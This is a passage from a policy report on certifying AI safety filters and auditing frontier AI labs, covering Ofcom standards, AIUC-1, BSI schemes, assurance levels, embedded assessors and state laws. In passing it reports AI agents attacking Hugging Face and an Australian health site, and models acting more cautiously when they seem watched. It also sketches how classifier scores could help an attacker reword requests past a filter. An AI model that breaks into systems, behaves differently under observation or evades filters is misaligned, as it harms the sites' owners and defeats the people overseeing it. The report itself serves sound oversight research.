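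The consultants mention a proposed four-year cycle and suggest linking accreditation to a version of the product. Ofcom couldn't require a significantly updated version until someone had reassessed it, while the old version would stay accredited until the four years ended. This could work for hash matching, where the method stays the same and the list of known files grows. It suits a chatbot filter badly, because the company would already have moved its customers to the new version, and attackers would have had years to study the old one.

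Ofcom hadn't ordered any service to use accredited technology by February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, because the minister hadn't yet approved the standards. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. The scores described above come from the May draft, and the final ones may differ because the minister was free to depart from Ofcom's advice. The consultants expected the scheme to take 6 to 14 months to set up and each assessment 4 to 9 months. If Ofcom started work in September, the first accredited product would arrive between July 2027 and August 2028.

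Demand for such products may grow in the meantime. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom will require certain services to use automated tools to find previously unknown abuse material, with new duties expected from early 2027. Ofcom is also considering whether to direct some services to use specific technologies, and plans to consult on this next year.

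### AIUC-1's quarterly attacks

AIUC-1 involves more frequent testing than Ofcom plans. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched the scheme in 2025 for companies that sell AI agents. An agent might read a customer's email, look up the order and pay a refund. An attacker can try to take control of the agent by hiding instructions in the email, a technique called *prompt injection*.

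The scheme has more than 50 controls in six domains, including safety, security and reliability, as Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An unofficial summary of one domain, *Security*, describes three controls that bear on safety layers:

- B001 calls for third parties to attack the system every quarter with prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful material in data the system uses).
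- B002 calls for monitoring that looks for injection patterns, with rules updated every quarter.
- B005 calls for a filter that checks inputs in real time, with a confidence threshold for each category of risk.

B005 comes closest to requiring an input classifier, but a vendor could set the threshold so high that the filter missed most attacks. The quarterly attacks could reveal this if they include the kinds of request the filter is supposed to stop.

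According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, AIUC first helps the vendor fix gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then runs technical tests for invented facts, prompt injection, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. Finally, an independent firm audits the evidence. Schellman, the firm where Sigman audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001, was the first auditor AIUC accredited. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of the vendor's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC-1 therefore contains a process audit, to which AIUC adds its own attacks.

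If AIUC helped a vendor block certain attacks and then tested the agent with the same ones, a pass would show little about whether it could block others. AIUC could avoid this by keeping the test attacks secret from the staff who help vendors.

A buyer also needs to know what counts as a pass. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, describes thousands of simulated attacks that a vendor's agent either passes or fails. That description would fit a rule that allowed no failures in 3,000 attacks as well as one that allowed 150, or one in 20.

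A vendor can satisfy some of the controls with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains, because these involve judgement and a vendor may need only documentation to meet them. Whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of judgement, so a certificate might be based on strong test results for prompt injection but only a written policy on dangerous advice.

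The quarterly tests fit the pace of AI releases much better than a three-year certificate. A vendor that always used the latest version of Fable would have changed its agent's model about once between tests. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser recommends also asking the vendor for the latest quarterly results.

### Who decides what AIUC-1 covers?

AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A vendor could submit a simple agent that answers questions about delivery times and leave out another that issues refunds. Buyers can protect themselves by asking which agent, model version and tools the audit covered.

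Zeltser's most serious criticism is that one company, AIUC, writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they have a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

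Their argument is partly persuasive, since few certifiers pay anything when a certified product fails. But an insurer can also accept a risky customer and charge a higher premium, which protects the insurer without making the agent any safer. Insurers also have reason to care only about losses their policies cover. An agent that pays out false refunds creates an obvious claim, but someone harmed by a stranger's use of a chatbot may have none, so insurers have the least incentive to prevent the harms that weapons filters are meant to stop.

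### BSI measures answers and certifies risk management

Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that BSI announced on 14 October 2026. One of them, the *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, tests a finished application, such as a chatbot or a tool that summarises documents. It can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts and relevant, how good summaries are, and how often output is toxic.

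Testing the finished application is a sound choice, because the result reflects the company's data, instructions and filters as well as the underlying model. For the same reason, BSI can't credit the result to the filter alone unless it also tests the application with the filter off.

Most of the measures concern ordinary quality. A bank's chatbot could answer 98% of mortgage questions correctly and still explain how to make a nerve agent to anyone who phrased the request the right way. Toxicity is the measure closest to what a safety layer does, but it can miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded. The announced measures include neither jailbreak resistance nor the share of harmless requests that the application refuses.

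At the end, the customer receives an independent evaluation of strengths and areas for improvement. This is closer to a laboratory's test report than to a certificate, and a customer could use it to set its own limits in a contract.

Under its second scheme, the *AI Risk Management Assessment*, BSI examines how well a company identifies, controls and manages the risks of a specific product. The scheme draws on NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 23894, a standard for AI risk management. A successful company gets a technical report, a certificate and the right to a "Mark of Trust". It can therefore display the mark without having had its product's answers measured. BSI's first scheme, which does measure them, gives the company only a report. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. Many of those leaders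 would probably assume that a mark on a chatbot meant someone had tested the chatbot.

In the third scheme, BSI assesses AI that identifies people remotely, sorts them by biometric features or recognises their emotions, when the EU's AI Act classes it as high-risk. BSI reviews the technical documents, the company's quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data. BSI doesn't yet have the official status to issue the certificates the Act requires, so the scheme is a pilot that helps companies prepare. The accuracy standard that might give its assessors a number to check is still in development.

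BSI's competitors, including DEKRA, SGS and several TÜV companies, offer a similar mix of technical tests, document reviews and preparation for the AI Act. Biometric Update warns that these services aren't interchangeable. The table applies the five questions to the schemes that come closest to certifying a safety layer, and to BSI's risk management scheme for comparison.

| Scheme | What it examines | Method | Public pass mark | Adaptive testing | When the result lapses |
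|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's draft standards | One detection product | Assessor grades the developer's evidence | Scores of 80, 60 and 40 out of 100 for evidence; no error limit | None by the assessor; the developer submits evidence about attacks | Four-year cycle proposed; effect of updates undecided in May 2026 |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent chosen by the vendor | Simulated attacks by AIUC, then an audit by another firm | Described as pass or fail, without a figure | Quarterly attacks; how far testers respond to each result is unclear | Annual audit, with retests every quarter |
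| BSI performance assessment | A finished language-model application | Measures of answer quality and toxicity | None reported | None reported | Not reported |
| BSI risk management assessment | How a company manages one product's risks | Assessment based on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | No error limit reported | None reported | Not reported |

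## Who would do the testing, and what access would they need?

An outside laboratory can measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers using only a customer account. It needs access that only the developer can grant to find out which safeguard stopped a request, or whether the company changed that safeguard after the test. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic opened some of their models and internal data to small teams of outside researchers. The companies limited what these teams could see and kept the right to remove confidential details from the teams' reports, and none of the teams set out to certify a filter. Several American states have also begun to regulate outside audits, but these audits mostly check whether developers follow their own rules.

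### What each kind of access can establish

The table matches six kinds of access with claims that a certificate for Alder, the invented chatbot company, might make.

| Access | What the tester can do | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests as an ordinary customer | The chatbot answers fewer than 1% of these harmful requests |
| Interface with safeguards switched on and off | Send the same requests with and without the filters | The filters stop 95% of the harmful answers the model would otherwise give |
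| Classifier scores and thresholds | See how close each request came to the cut-off | At the cut-off in use, the input classifier misses fewer than 1% |
| Model weights and activations | Run a probe, vary the steering, identify the saved version | This probe, on this version of the model, flags 90% of attacks |
| Production logs | Compare the tested settings with those customers had | The tested cut-off was in use from December to February |
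| Staff and documents | Interview people and read records | Engineers repair a reported jailbreak within seven days |

Suppose a laboratory sends Alder's chatbot 2,000 harmful requests through an ordinary account and gets 20 harmful answers, a rate of 1%. It then repeats the test with the filters off. If the main model alone gives 800 harmful answers, the filters stopped 780 of them, or 97.5%. If the model gives only 30, the filters stopped 10, or a third. Customers would see the same 1% rate in both cases, but only the filters that stopped 97.5% would be much use to a company that wanted to put them in front of another model.

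METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning, among other things (METR, 2026). Results from a version without safeguards show what the model can do but, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out in August, not what customers will encounter. OpenAI made this point after tests by two outside partners had gone wrong and models had acted beyond the intended boundaries. A laboratory that switches safeguards off therefore needs strong barriers of its own.

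Classifier scores help the laboratory avoid repeating tests as well as locate faults. Once it has a score for every request, it can calculate both error rates at any cut-off. If Alder later wants to move its cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7, the laboratory can calculate the new error rates from the existing scores, provided that the classifier and the traffic haven't changed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for how outsiders should get such access. It recommends secure test environments that stop confidential material from leaking and prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides in this way, but so far only on small systems outside live products.

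### Is the tested system the one customers use?

The product a laboratory tests can differ from the one the company sells, even if both use the same model. Brundage and colleagues call this *configuration drift*. The company might relax a filter's threshold, swap in another classifier, or send some users' requests to a different model at busy times. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the laboratory tested a trial set-up that engineers adjusted before launch.

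The laboratory can check fairly cheaply whether a filter works the same way for ordinary users as it does on the test interface, by buying ordinary accounts and sending the same kinds of request through them. If 20 of 2,000 harmful requests succeed on the test interface and 60 of 2,000 succeed through the ordinary accounts, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the company might ban those accounts for misuse, or the testers might break its terms of service. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to create "safe harbours", which would protect researchers and auditors who test in good faith and follow good practice.

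Ordinary accounts also help because a model may treat testers differently from other users. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments in which Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at an AI lab. A test account in a lab's name could therefore make a chatbot look slightly safer than it is. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model when it doesn't "think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. A certifier could use samples to confirm that the product matches the tested version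 and look for new attacks separately.

Neither method shows what happened between visits. To check that, the certifier needs production logs that record the cut-off and classifier version in use each day. Because the company keeps the logs, the certifier also needs some assurance that nobody has edited them.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

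| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. An interface to several versions, with safety classifiers switched on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months. A partial view of the model's internals; power to remove every safeguard; decision records, past incidents and interviews | Negligence; company test results chosen to look good | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
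| AAL-3, high | Several years. A full view of all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

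At AAL-1, the auditors trust most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by rerunning some of the company's own tests. At AAL-3, an oversight body reads the full reports and can inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, because its designers imagine governments using it to check each other's compliance with a treaty.

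Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for every frontier AI developer, and AAL-2 soon for those with the most advanced models. Their rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for AAL-2, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

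Much of the access useful for testing a safety layer comes at the lowest level, AAL-1, where auditors can switch classifiers on and off. Checking that the audited model is the deployed one is part of AAL-2. So an AAL-1 audit could produce a good test report on a filter, but certifying the product on sale would require at least that check. Certifying a probe would also require the access to the model's internals that AAL-2 provides.

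A high level means that an auditor has established the findings with high assurance, even if the finding is that a company's filters are very poor. The levels include no pass marks. Buyers could easily misread "AAL-3" as a safety grade, as they might misread Ofcom's 80 out of 100.

### The case for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues think the company as a whole is the most important thing to audit. An auditor who examines one component can be right about it and still give the public the wrong idea of the risk. Alder could illustrate all four of the ways they describe:

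- It submits its main chatbot, but also sells a version to businesses with the filter turned off.
- It relaxes the filter's threshold a month after the audit.
- Its filter works well on single messages, but a software agent built on the same model splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps.
- Its public interface is secure, but a thief copies the model's weights from a poorly protected server and runs them without any filter.

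Auditors should look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Interviews show who wrote the company's documents and under what pressure, which helps auditors judge how far to trust them.

The argument is convincing against anyone who treats a filter certificate as proof that Alder is a safe company, but it's a weaker objection to the certificate itself, whose only claim is that a named filter, at a named cut-off, misses fewer than 1% of certain requests. That claim can be true and useful even if Alder's servers are badly guarded. Brundage and colleagues accept that some audits will focus on particular components, if the conclusions mention the wider context.

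They also warn that auditors tend to examine what is easiest to read instead of what matters most. In a company-wide audit, too, a team with three months to cover staff, servers, governance and a dozen models could easily spend most of that time on policies and meeting notes, and produce a process audit with a few test results. Many of the paper's listed contributors work for organisations that carry out such audits, including METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the company behind AIUC-1. Their experience makes the proposal practical, but their employers would also gain work from it.

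### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". His promise followed a pledge by Anthropic, made after OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Their agreements mainly concern *alignment*, or how far a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

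| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model from that run, with its training, test and monitoring records |
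| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further detail |

Publication terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about that model. It can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

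Apollo Research will publish two reports under an agreement with OpenAI, whose terms the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

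Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. As thezvi remarks, this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to call it an independent assessment.

The agreements would do little to help certify a filter against misuse. METR's second project comes closest. It is a broader test, provisionally agreed with OpenAI, of the monitors that watch models for unauthorised behaviour. These monitors are also safety layers, and METR recently stress-tested one. Apollo's work on whether a model's suspicious reasoning would be detectable is relevant to them too. But no assessor has the task of measuring how many chemical-weapons requests the classifiers miss. According to thezvi, none of the four assessors checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments either, so the agreements don't amount to a process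 audit.

Critics mainly objected that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the assessors' staff and chooses whom they may speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

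Von Arx's complaint matters most when assessors don't yet know what to ask, since an employee may point out a danger that no document mentions. It matters less for a laboratory testing a filter, which could measure the miss rate without reading anyone's messages. Even so, an engineer might tell the laboratory that a large customer's traffic bypasses the filter.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR broader access to study a narrower question: how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR's team worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. On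 the scale of assurance levels, this access probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals and describe the kinds of evidence removed. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster.

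His reasons apply much less to a filter. A competitor could learn almost nothing about building a better model from a miss rate, a false alarm rate and the number of test items. A laboratory would have to withhold any attack that still works, but it could publish the rates and the sampling procedure. Measured properties are therefore easier to report openly than most of what METR studied.

METR also had enough freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Someone who only checked whether Anthropic had filled in its risk report would not have reached that view.

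McCandlish says this work is separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic promised in September. Krywko reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving those evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

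### Who pays, and who sets the scope?

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI provides computing, devices and desks. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models free of charge, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Someone else therefore has to pay the assessors' salaries. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such assessors, have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations, and staff who move between the industry and the assessors.

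Donations are also an uncertain way to fund routine certification. If Alder's filter needs a new test every few months, somebody must pay for each one, and in most kinds of product certification the manufacturer pays. Brundage and colleagues would allow companies to pay for their own audits at the lower levels, with disclosure of financial ties and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

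An assessor who takes no money may still want to be invited back. In the current pilots, the company decides whether to invite an assessor back and makes the final decision on scope. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. METR chooses its own priorities, but only within one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

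OpenAI has also tried to shape the wider field. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or add evidence about them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors this September, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. A delay for repairs makes sense when the finding is a working jailbreak. But if the company chooses which claims are tested, assessors may never examine the weakest part of the system. A published standard for filters would remove most of this discretion, because it would set the harm policy, the kinds of input and the error limits before any company signed a contract.

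### Who may publish?

The terms have improved since June. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. By November, METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI could at least tell readers when missing evidence affected a conclusion.

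That is enough for research, where a reader can weigh a finding against its gaps. Certification needs a firmer rule, because buyers usually see only that a certificate is missing, which could mean that the product failed or that the company never applied. If Alder could stop the laboratory from reporting a failed test, Alder could quietly try again until it passed. The contract would have to let the certifier publish the result, the date and the number of attempts even if Alder objected.

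### Who checks the checkers?

The assessors at OpenAI don't yet work under anything like the accreditation rules that bind certifiers and laboratories. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman examined the 19-page standard and found large gaps. Its employment question covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. He contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

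One member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own disclosures, but METR still truthfully answered "No" to the employment question. He also points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and that Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't forbid the arrangement. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire or has influenced its work. These gaps are easy to close, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

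Personal ties are harder to regulate. Chiodo says auditors mainly need access to people, but he fears that an auditor who has a desk in the office and gets invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise colleagues. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls embedding auditors this way "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Filter testing largely avoids the problem because a laboratory can do most of the work on its own premises, using test items that Alder's staff never see.

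A standard would also have to ensure that testers are competent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to its report that one testing firm, Irregular, was the source of the misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Independence rules would not have prevented those errors, but an accreditation body that examined how the firm set up its tests might have.

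Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with tiers and specialisms. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States. For filters, part of this structure already exists. An accredited product certifier could take responsibility for the certificate and commission the measurements from an accredited laboratory, which could hire specialists to write requests and attack the system. The certifier would then not need its own experience of jailbreaks, and specialists at METR or Apollo could contribute without becoming certifiers.

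### Are there enough testers?

The outside teams are tiny compared with the companies they examine. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff eleven weeks. Apollo's six people will spend a total of 24 months at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, a team of three had six days on site after the Hugging Face attack, and had so much material to review that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

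If ten frontier products each needed four assessments a year as large as METR's, the work would occupy about 24 people full-time. Even that many could be hard to find, because few people have the right skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. A filter test needs a narrower range of people: statisticians, skilled attackers, and chemists or biologists who can write realistic requests and judge the answers. It also suits automation once the laboratory has a good set of test items. The shortage of qualified people is therefore a better reason to start with filters than to wait until someone can audit whole companies.

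### What the laws require

A law can make a safety layer's performance count only if it gives the outside party a standard to measure it against. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, passed in 2025, leaves frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. As passed, it required large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but didn't require them to hire any. It has inspired New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois.

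Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on publication, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois bill, compares the new auditors to the accounting firms that check company accounts.

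A company doesn't write the accounting standards its auditor applies, but Illinois developers write the safety frameworks that the law requires them to follow, so the comparison with financial auditing is less favorable than it seems. If Alder promised in its framework that a filter would flag 70% of harmful requests, an auditor might find that Alder had complied even if the filter missed the other 30%.

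| Law or code | Role of the outside party | What it checks against |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Government bodies verify companies' claims; private assessors are optional | The developer's own framework and disclosures |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Mainly the developer's own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | The law and the developer's own framework |
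| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Working groups write standards for auditors; the state registers them | Standards still to be written |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies how to license auditors | Nothing yet |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators test the riskiest general-purpose models, with exceptions | The developer's own criteria for acceptable risk |

The EU's code, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring measurement. Companies that sign the July 2025 version agree to have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models. They may skip outside testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator. The tests produce measurements, but each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

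The code also covers more kinds of harm than two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Brundage and colleagues found that both laws leave out harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence and help with self-harm. The code covers these in part. An audit under either state law could therefore ignore a filter for self-harm requests.

At the federal level, OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord. California's SB 813 leaves more room for a measurable requirement than the other state laws do. The state's Government Operations Agency must convene working groups to set standards and procedures for auditors, and AB 1405 allows only those on the state's register to offer or conduct AI audits. If the working groups cover only auditors' qualifications and conduct, a registered auditor will still judge Alder by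 Alder's own rules. If they also specify how to test a filter, every registered auditor could report the same two error rates, and a later law could set limits for them.

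## Why is it hard for standards bodies and frontier labs to agree on technical standards?

Frontier labs know the most about how well their filters work, but they have several reasons not to agree on a common pass mark. The first lab to accept a strict one would annoy its users while its rivals changed nothing. Publishing test details could help attackers, and competitors who write rules together could be accused of shutting others out. Companies and governments made several attempts at common rules for frontier AI in 2026, but none is known to have produced an error limit for a safety layer by early December.

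### The labs have the evidence

Suppose a committee wants to limit false alarms from weapons filters to 0.1%. Alder, the invented chatbot company, replies that its filter would then miss 20% of harmful requests, and asks for a limit of 1%. Alder may be right, but to check, the committee would need a sample of Alder's ordinary traffic, the filter's scores and people who can interpret them. Alder controls the traffic and the scores, employs many of the people, and has an interest in the answer. Its competitor Birch may have data that contradict Alder's claim, but sharing them would expose weaknesses in Birch's own filter.

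Governments have the same problem with incidents. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, the government called the disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). To encourage openness, an Australian parliamentary committee has since suggested that regulators should not be able to penalise a company on the basis of certain information it had to report about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). A standards committee could ask for similar protection for failed filter tests. This would give labs less to fear from regulators, but it would not protect them from the reactions of customers and rivals.

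Independent experts are scarce too. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a joint standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 names two people the planners considered as scientific advisers. Beth Barnes runs METR, which assesses models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Both are natural choices, but they would have to judge organisations they already work with.

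### What can a committee publish?

An error limit alone reveals little to an attacker. A list of what the laboratory tested is more useful, because an attacker who sees that a certificate covers 20 languages can try one that isn't listed. But buyers need that list, and an attacker could find an unprotected language by trial and error anyway.

A filter's scores are more sensitive because they can help an attacker get past it. Suppose the filter blocks anything above 0.8, and an attacker rewords a request and lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.85. The filter blocks both versions, so the attacker would have to see the scores to know that the rewording was helping. The test items are the most sensitive, because they would also show an attacker what the testers had overlooked.

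Standards committees usually circulate drafts among their members, and many of the people who know the most about filters work for companies that make them. If a draft included the test items, those companies could see them before their filters were tested. A committee could instead write the sampling procedure and error limits openly and leave the test items to a laboratory that no member controls.

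Labs also worry about what their competitors might learn, and Anthropic cut parts of METR's report partly for this reason. Error rates reveal little about how to build a model, but competitors could still use them in advertising. Birch could advertise a miss rate of 2% against Alder's 3%, even if the difference came from chance. The figures in today's system cards measure things too different to compare, which may benefit a lab with a weak filter.

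### The cost of going first

Suppose Alder and Birch are the only two chatbot companies, and each has to decide whether to adopt a strict pass mark. All amounts are invented and in millions of dollars a year. Meeting the pass mark costs a company 2 in testing and engineering. If only one company adopts it, that company loses another 3 in profit to its rival, because customers tired of false alarms switch. If both adopt it, customers have no reason to switch, and each company gains 4 because fewer incidents put buyers off chatbots. One company can't secure this gain alone, because an incident at the other would hurt both.

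The table gives Alder's result first and Birch's second. If Birch alone adopted the pass mark, the numbers in the middle column would swap places.

| Situation | Neither adopts | Only Alder adopts | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 0, 0 | −5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Pass mark takes effect only if both meet it by a shared date | 0, 0 | Not possible | 2, 2 |
| Law with an expected fine of 6 for each company that doesn't adopt | −6, −6 | −5, −3 | 2, 2 |
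| New buyer, worth 8, that accepts only certified products | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |

Without outside pressure, Alder does better by refusing the pass mark, whether or not Birch adopts it. Refusing gets Alder 0 instead of −5 if Birch also refuses, and 3 instead of 2 if Birch adopts. Birch faces the same choice, so neither adopts and each misses out on a gain of 2.

Promising to meet a shared date is not enough, because each company would still earn 3 by breaking the promise while the other kept it. A shared date works if the pass mark takes effect only once a laboratory has confirmed that both filters meet it, since neither company can then be held to it alone. Birch might still loosen its filter afterwards. If the laboratory retests every quarter and Alder withdraws as soon as Birch fails, Birch would gain an extra 0.25 in the quarter when it cheated and lose 0.5 in every quarter after that.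 Frequent tests therefore make the agreement easier to keep and give buyers more recent results.

A law changes the choice if the fine is large enough. An expected fine of 6, such as a fine of 12 with an even chance of getting caught, makes adopting better whatever the other company does. An expected fine of 3 would stop either company from dropping out once both had adopted, but neither would want to go first, because going first costs 5. A government that could pass only a weak law might therefore get the same result by combining it with a shared adoption date.

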